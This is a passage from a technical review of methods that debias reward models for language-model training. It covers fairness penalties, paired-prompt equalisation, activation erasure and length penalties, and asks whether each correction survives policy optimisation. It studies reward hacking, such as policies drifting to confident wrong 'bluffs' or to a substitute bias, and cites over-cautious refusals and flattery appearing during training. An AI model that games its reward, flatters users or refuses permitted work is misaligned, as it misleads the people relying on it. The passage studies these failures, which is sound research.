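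| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

The unconditional penalty halved the average, and the conditional penalty lowered it by about 30 percent. (The six figures for the conditional penalty average 0.089, so the reported 0.084 is slightly too low.) In GPT-4o's comparisons with the ordinary policy on 1,000 general prompts, quality changed little.

Two of the effects increased, which the averages don't show. Both penalties raised the effect of explicit age from 0.007 to 0.018, which is still small. The conditional penalty also raised the effect of implicit gender from 0.181 to 0.264. These figures are in log-odds, so if one gender had a 50 percent chance of a yes, the other's chance would rise from about 54.5 to 56.6 percent. A developer who cared most about gender would have been better off with the ordinary reward model than with the conditional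 penalty, even though the penalty had a lower average effect.

The results also do not show how the penalty worked. If the demographic term is in the prompt, both responses belong to the same group, so the reward model can lower the penalty by shifting all of that prompt's scores equally, which does not change their ranking. The policies' decisions did change, so the penalty probably did more than shift scores equally.

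### Equalising rewards across paired prompts

Demir and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and corrected how a policy learns from it. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and standardises their rewards within that group. GRPO never compares responses to different prompts, so it does not discourage a policy from answering men and women differently.

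They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). A language model labelled the pairs using a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts:

- **Invariant (1,737 pairs):** both users should get the same advice, as with cooking instructions.
- **Dependent (379 pairs):** a correct answer must use the identity, as with a request for notable female filmmakers.
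- **Agnostic (466 pairs):** either approach is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

For invariant pairs, the simplest form of their method, Reward Expectation Matching, penalises ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average rewards of the responses to the two prompts. This gap includes the reward model's constant shift between prompts, so it can be nonzero even when the policy treats both users alike. A transformed version avoids this by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt:

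½(mean r(x, y) − mean r(x, τ(y′)))²

Here x might be the female prompt, y a response to it and y′ a response to the male prompt, while τ swaps gendered words such as "he" and "she". A second term makes the same comparison under the male prompt. If, under the female prompt, the responses written for the woman score 6.0 on average and those written for the man score 5.4 after the swap, the 0.6 gap must come from the responses.

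The researchers began with a policy fine-tuned on conversations that never mentioned people, which was nearly invariant but not very helpful. Ordinary GRPO made it more helpful but also more biased, leaving it with the largest gap on DiscrimEval's explicit questions and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. In Wang and colleagues' table, ordinary reinforcement learning similarly raised the average effect of explicit identity from 0.007 to 0.018, though it lowered the implicit average.

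All four corrections that Demir and colleagues tried reached about the same reward as ordinary GRPO on prompts that did not mention identity. Language-model judges gave the transformed version the highest scores. They assessed whether a response's content, tone and assumed ability would stay the same for the other group, and whether it made needless comments about identity. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, so small differences in these scores mean little. Every correction slowed the growth of bias, but none kept the policy as invariant as it had been at the start.

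Equal average rewards do not guarantee equivalent answers, because very different answers can earn the same reward. Without the transformation, some responses still framed their advice around identity for only one group. Another correction, which matched next-word probabilities under the two prompts, did well on yes-or-no questions but poorly in open-ended writing. Asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the policy described a job centred on gender inclusion, while its answer about the male executive explained why gender doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues' discrimination results come entirely from yes-or-no decisions, so they may miss such differences.

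### When identity should affect the answer

Wang and colleagues count any effect of age on the kidney transplant decision as discrimination. That is debatable, since age affects both the risk of surgery and how long a patient is likely to benefit. Implicit age accounts for about 60 percent of the total reduction from the unconditional penalty, so some of the apparent gain in fairness may come from ignoring a relevant fact.

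Sex can be just as relevant. Suppose a 55-year-old asks which cancer screenings to book. List A includes a mammogram, and list B includes a discussion of prostate testing. A good reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0 for a woman, and does the reverse for a man. The remedies affect this reward model differently:

- **Erasure just before the reward head** need not do any harm. If both lists are equally common, the average reward is 0.5 for each sex, so there is no difference in average reward to remove. Erasing sex in an earlier layer is riskier, because later layers may need it to check whether a list suits the patient.
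- **An independence penalty** also permits the correct scores, since half the rewards are 1 and half are 0 for each sex.
- **Training on paired prompts as ties** would force each list to get the same score for both sexes. The model would then rank the lists the same way for everyone, and one sex would get the wrong advice.

Erasure and the independence penalty constrain overall averages or distributions, but not how identity interacts with the content of the answer. They therefore allow useful tailoring here, but can also leave harmful tailoring in place, such as a warm tone that earns points only for women. Paired prompts do constrain that interaction, so a developer has to decide which pairs to treat as invariant.

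Demir and colleagues made that decision by labelling pairs. Of their 1,144 pairs based on health questions, they labelled 77 percent invariant, 8 percent dependent and 15 percent agnostic. These shares partly reflect their rules, which treat positively framed requests as invariant by default and allow a dependent label only with a citation of specific content that should differ. They acknowledge that such judgments are contestable. Their pairs do not vary age, so the transplant question would need a separate policy.

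In a further experiment, they trained on both invariant and dependent pairs but equalised rewards only on the invariant ones. The judges' scores for written answers on dependent pairs fell during training under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to their starting level with this correction. However, the final DiscrimEval gap was no smaller with the correction than under ordinary GRPO. The corrected version also did worse on multiple-choice questions where the groups warrant different treatment, so the selective correction did not fully teach the policy when identity matters.

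Erasure can also be selective if a researcher has labels for the legitimate information. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from language models while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B before erasure, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.88 and SPLINCE to 0.82, both close to 1, which would mean no effect. The factor for factual gender fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE but only to 13.43 with SPLINCE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE strengthened the effect of factual gender instead of preserving it, raising the factor from 15.71 to 24.27. Using this approach on a reward model would require labels for cases where identity should affect the score. It would also fail if the relevant fact and the stereotype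 shared a single direction in the activations.

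## Selection and reinforcement learning: whether corrections hold under optimisation

A correction that works on a fixed test set can fail once a developer optimises a policy against the corrected reward model, because the policy moves towards responses that the test set rarely contained. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which researchers call the reference policy. In the ideal result, the probability of response y is

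π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose 1 percent of a policy's responses are bluffs (short, confident and wrong), and a corrected reward model scores them 2 points above everything else. If bluffs are the wrong response in 1 percent of test pairs, this flaw lowers accuracy by one percentage point. But bluffs make up 36 percent of the optimised policy's responses with β = 0.5, and 97 percent with β = 0.25. Best-of-64 selection returns a bluff 47 percent of the time. Equal average scores do not prevent this, as in the earlier example where an activation of 2 or −2 led best-of-8 selection to favour long answers.

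### Linear reliance and the possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues study cases where a developer removes one bias and the optimised policy shifts towards another. They call this reward bias substitution. Their starting point is a list of measurable features, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, and a fixed set of responses, the audit data. Linear reliance is the set of coefficients from regressing the reward on all the features at once:

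g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ r]

where φ is the vector of features and the averages run over the audit data. The standard correction for feature i subtracts gᵢφᵢ from the reward. If the regression gives 0.8 points per 100 words and 0.5 points per unit of confidence, the correction deducts 0.8 points per 100 words. Repeating the regression on the same data then gives exactly 0 for length and still 0.5 for confidence, so the length check passes by construction.

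Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by comparing the policy optimised against the original reward with the one optimised against the corrected reward. They look at the changes in true quality and in the average of every spurious feature other than the target.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
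| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the deduction was too large or because the feature carried real information about quality. Testing weaker corrections helps to tell these apart. If a weaker correction gives better quality than no correction, the deduction was too large.

The outcome can also depend on the audit data. In one of their simulations, the reward contains both length and the square of length, so its slope differs between short and long responses. When the correction is fitted to audit data of average length, it removes a bonus of 1.0 points per unit of length. When it is fitted to shorter responses, it estimates a slope of −1.4 and adds a length bonus instead. The first correction leads to harmful substitution and the second to contaminated success, even though the reward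 model and reference policy are the same.

### Why no score on the audit data can separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit data can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score has access to true quality. Their proof constructs four situations that look identical in the audit data but end differently:

1. Each response has a length, a confidence and a quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the reward model's score is length + confidence + quality.
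2. In the audit data, the three features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The reliance on each is therefore 1, and correcting for length leaves confidence + quality.
3. The four reference policies also produce features with mean 0 and variance 1, but the correlations between length and the other two features differ.
4. Optimising against a length bonus of 1 raises average length by 1/β. It also shifts each other feature by that feature's correlation with length, divided by β. Removing the bonus reverses these shifts.

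| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The audit data, the true reward and both versions of the reward model are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them is the same too. Adding more features or test pairs to the audit data does not change this.

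Confidence falls in the row labelled harmful substitution, although that outcome is supposed to involve a policy exploiting confidence instead of length. The definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even an improvement. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise, and the proof still works. But the definition could still label a correction "contaminated" merely because it also reduced a second bias.

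The proof subtracts a feature from the score, but it applies to both erasure and counterfactual training. If the three features are the coordinates of an activation and the reward head gives each a weight of 1, then LEACE and orthogonal projection, fitted to the audit data, both remove the length coordinate and leave confidence + quality. This reward is also counterfactually invariant to length, because changing length alone does not affect it. It incurs no independence penalty on the audit data, because length is independent of the other two features there. Even a perfect version of either remedy can therefore lead to any of the four outcomes.

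The theorem does not show how often audit scores mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. These correlations suggest that a benchmark score is useful but far from decisive evidence of how well a policy will perform.

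The proof also depends on the audit data differing from the reference policy's own responses. If the responses come from that policy and β is known, a researcher can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would do. This estimate is poor when optimisation favours rare responses. With a sample of 500 responses from the bluffing policy, for example, the estimate would depend on about five bluffs.

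A companion theorem states that measuring true quality and the other spurious features under both optimised policies is enough to identify the outcome. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but measuring true quality and listing the right features are difficult in practice.

Ranking accuracy also does not detect changes in scale. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but the ideal policy then behaves as if β had doubled. For example, the hedging edit of Fein and colleagues cut one Skywork model's average margin from 20.2 to 5.2 points while barely changing its accuracy. A developer who kept the same β would then optimise much less strongly. This matters less for GRPO, which standardises rewards and so cancels a uniform change of scale.

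### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points per 100 tokens of response. They used four random seeds for each of three values of λ.

They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. A language model judged the answers. They also tested multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU.

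| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The larger penalty shortened responses by 34 tokens, raised stated confidence by 0.04 and lowered trivia accuracy by 0.15. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, but that whole interval lies below the 0.53 to 0.58 found without a penalty. Training without a penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

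Lamparth and colleagues classify this result as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. The evidence for damage is stronger than for that explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four-fifths of the growth came from lower accuracy. Without the small rise in confidence, the result would count as overcorrection under the classification in their table.

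Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. But the reward model had the same preferences at λ = 0, when confidence did not rise. The penalty may have acted more directly, because hedges add tokens. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, which adds a penalty of 0.7 points at λ = 8. Neither mechanism explains why the policy gave more wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence in the trained policy's responses. They also did not count refusals, though they consider an increase unlikely.

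The strength of the penalty probably matters too. At λ = 4, responses ended up close to their original length, and the changes in confidence and calibration were of borderline statistical significance. The damage was clear at λ = 8, where responses became shorter than before training. A correction that only cancelled the reward model's length bonus might do much less harm, although even the smaller penalty did not improve trivia accuracy.

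Other biases could also have grown. Among 14,375 responses from eight language models to people describing personal conflicts, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery. In the GRPO experiment, however, there was no significant change in how often policies abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, who trained three other policies with a similar length penalty and saw over-cautious refusals late in training. Such refusals are nearly the opposite of overconfidence, so it seems hard to predict which flaw will appear.

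### How far the penalty result carries over

The experiment used a length penalty, not activation erasure or counterfactual training. A length penalty lowers the reward for every added token, including the tokens in a useful hedge. Erasure fitted to pairs of equal quality removes the reward head's weight on length without adding a penalty. But if the longer responses in the fitting data were also better, erasure can leave a negative weight on length, as the two-coordinate example showed, and would then act more like the penalty in the experiment.

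Counterfactual training with ties also aims for zero effect, so it should not create the same incentive to drop hedges, but it carries the risk that retraining can change the weights on other features. Suppose annotators like length for its own sake and are indifferent to confidence, but the two have a correlation of 0.5 in the training data. A linear regression that can't use length will give confidence a weight of 0.5, because confidence is now a proxy for length. This happens during reward training, before policy optimisation.

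An independence penalty discourages the reward model from substituting confidence for length, because a reward based on confidence would still differ between long and short responses. Projection does not refit the reward head to annotators' choices, so it avoids this substitution unless the developer retrains the head afterwards.

Wang and colleagues' causal reward model reduced the policy's use of a planted phrase and some discrimination after reinforcement learning. This is more direct evidence about training than the penalty experiment provides. The tests covered the targeted biases and general quality, but not whether the policy became overconfident.

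### Best-of-64 selection after erasure

Fein and colleagues tested their length projection under best-of-64 selection, using responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, they fitted the length direction on 293 prompts by comparing the two longest responses to each prompt with the two shortest, then tested it on 512 other prompts. They compared the projection with Zeyu Huang and colleagues' locally weighted regression, which uses one curve for all prompts.

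The table shows the average correlation between reward and length within each prompt. The win rates, which are statistically adjusted for length, compare the responses chosen by each corrected reward model with those chosen by the original. A win rate of 50 percent means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, no edit | Correlation, projection | Correlation, global curve | Win rate, projection (%) | Win rate, global curve (%) |
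|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7 | 48.2 |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

Projection reduced the mean absolute correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, while the global curve raised it to 0.12. Projection also improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models, though by less than 2 points in the three Skywork models.

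The AllenAI model got worse, with a win rate of 46.2 percent, significantly below 50, even though projection had removed most of its slight preference for short responses. A near-zero correlation within prompts is therefore not enough to show that a correction helped. One possible cause is that the longest responses to an open-ended prompt in the fitting data may be more complete than the shortest ones, so the direction may have contained some quality as well as length. Without measurements of other features, we can't tell whether the AllenAI result is overcorrection or substitution.

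For grade-school mathematics, the corrections were fitted on 512 questions and tested on 807 others. The next table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

| Reward model | No edit | Projection | Global curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
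| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| Mean | 62.1 | 62.8 | 61.2 |

The rise in the mean from 62.1 to 62.8 percent comes entirely from DeBERTa. The average of the other four models stayed at 69.4 percent. Their original correlations with length on these questions were all between −0.024 and 0.030, so there was little bias to remove. Projection did no measurable harm to these four models, but this result does not show that it improves modern reward models.

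The global curve probably did badly because it fits the relationship between reward and length across all prompts together. Suppose solutions to an easy question average 100 words and score 4, solutions to a hard question average 200 words and score 2, and length makes no difference within either question. Across both questions, the reward falls by 2 points per 100 words. Subtracting that slope gives longer solutions to the same question an extra 2 points per 100 words. This would explain why the global curve produced positive correlations within mathematics questions, of 0.07 to 0.15 in the four newer models. The reverse may have happened on AlpacaEval, if prompts that call for long responses also tend to get high scores.

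Lamparth and colleagues report the same numbers for the two corrections. The papers share authors and the results come from one experiment, so this is not an independent replication. Best-of-64 selection is also a fairly mild test, because it can only choose among responses that the reference policy already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can make very rare responses common.

### Preference training with CIRM

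*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tested its neuron edit, CIRM, by using edited reward models to label training data. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

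The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against GPT-4 Turbo, first with an adjustment for length and then without.

| Policy and reward model | No correction | Length penalty | Locally weighted regression | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5 / 47.5 | 44.5 / 40.2 | 39.8 / 47.6 | 41.9 / 50.1 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8 / 49.7 | 44.0 / 46.9 | 43.1 / 47.1 | 39.5 / 51.2 |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.8 / 57.2 | 61.5 / 50.0 | 59.9 / 55.6 | 59.2 / 56.6 |
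| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3 / 58.6 | 61.0 / 54.6 | 60.6 / 51.3 | 57.8 / 60.5 |

CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate in all four settings, by 2.2 points on average, and the ordinary win rate in three. The length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate more, by 5.4 points, but lowered the ordinary win rate by about as much. Judges often favour longer responses, so this bias may explain part of that drop.

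On MT-Bench, where a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, CIRM raised the score by 0.08 in two settings and lowered it by 0.02 and 0.12 in the other two. These results do not support the study's claim of consistent improvement without trade-offs. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, three of the four policies improved, by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

It is also doubtful that reduced bias caused the gains with FsfairX. The original FsfairX labelled the longer response as preferred in 63.2 percent of pairs that differed in length, and the version with CIRM did so in 63.4 percent. The biases towards paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text also grew slightly. Only the bias towards words repeated from the prompt shrank, by 0.3 points.

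Chance differences between training runs could be as large as the reported gains. When the researchers left out the part of the edit that targets exclamation marks, which covers only 100 neurons, the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 39.5 to 37.1 percent, lower than with no correction. Several runs per setting would show how much of the variation is noise.

The results for GRM contain a possible case of substitution. The length penalty reversed the length bias, reducing the share of pairs in which the longer response won from 54.9 to 25.7 percent. After training on the penalised labels, Gemma's responses to MT-Bench questions averaged 1,194 characters, compared with 1,538 after training on the original labels and 1,323 before training. Exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per response, even though the penalised labels favoured them less than the original labels did,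 so anyone auditing the labels would have expected a decrease. However, the increase is small, and it did not occur with FsfairX.

The study also compared these small reward models with a 70-billion-parameter one that scored 96.6 percent on RewardBench, ten points above the uncorrected FsfairX. With the larger model's labels, the policies' win rates were between 0.1 points lower and 3.7 points higher than with FsfairX's labels. This agrees with Lamparth and colleagues' warning that benchmark accuracy does not determine how good the resulting policy is.

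DPO on fixed pairs is a weaker test than reinforcement learning because the reward model never scores the new responses that the policy learns to produce. It therefore cannot reinforce flaws that appear only in those responses.

### What would count as adequate evidence

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two cases from the review's own best-of-64 tests. Another twelve measured an improvement in the resulting policy but did not report changes in a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the optimised policy. None provided enough evidence to establish success by the review's definition, although this does not show that all 30 methods failed.

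A convincing test of either remedy would optimise the same reference policy against the original and corrected reward models, using both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, with several seeds. It would repeat this for a second reference policy from a different family. It would judge quality by something other than the reward model, such as whether answers are correct. It would also report length, confidence, agreement with the user and formatting in the final responses, since a bias outside the measured set could still grow. Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment used only one policy and one reward model.

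Researchers should decide in advance how large a change in each feature they will tolerate. By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change within sampling error as zero, which makes it easier for a small study to report no side effects. Researchers should also run the correction at several strengths and compare policies that have moved equally far from the reference policy. Otherwise, a correction that merely shrinks the rewards could look safer because the policy has changed less.

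To test erasure, researchers should remeasure the link between reward and length in the optimised policy's responses, separately for each prompt, because the guarantee applies only to the data used for fitting. To test counterfactual training, they should rewrite those responses to change the targeted signal, check whether the score still stays the same, and compare the results with those of a control reward model given ordinary further training.
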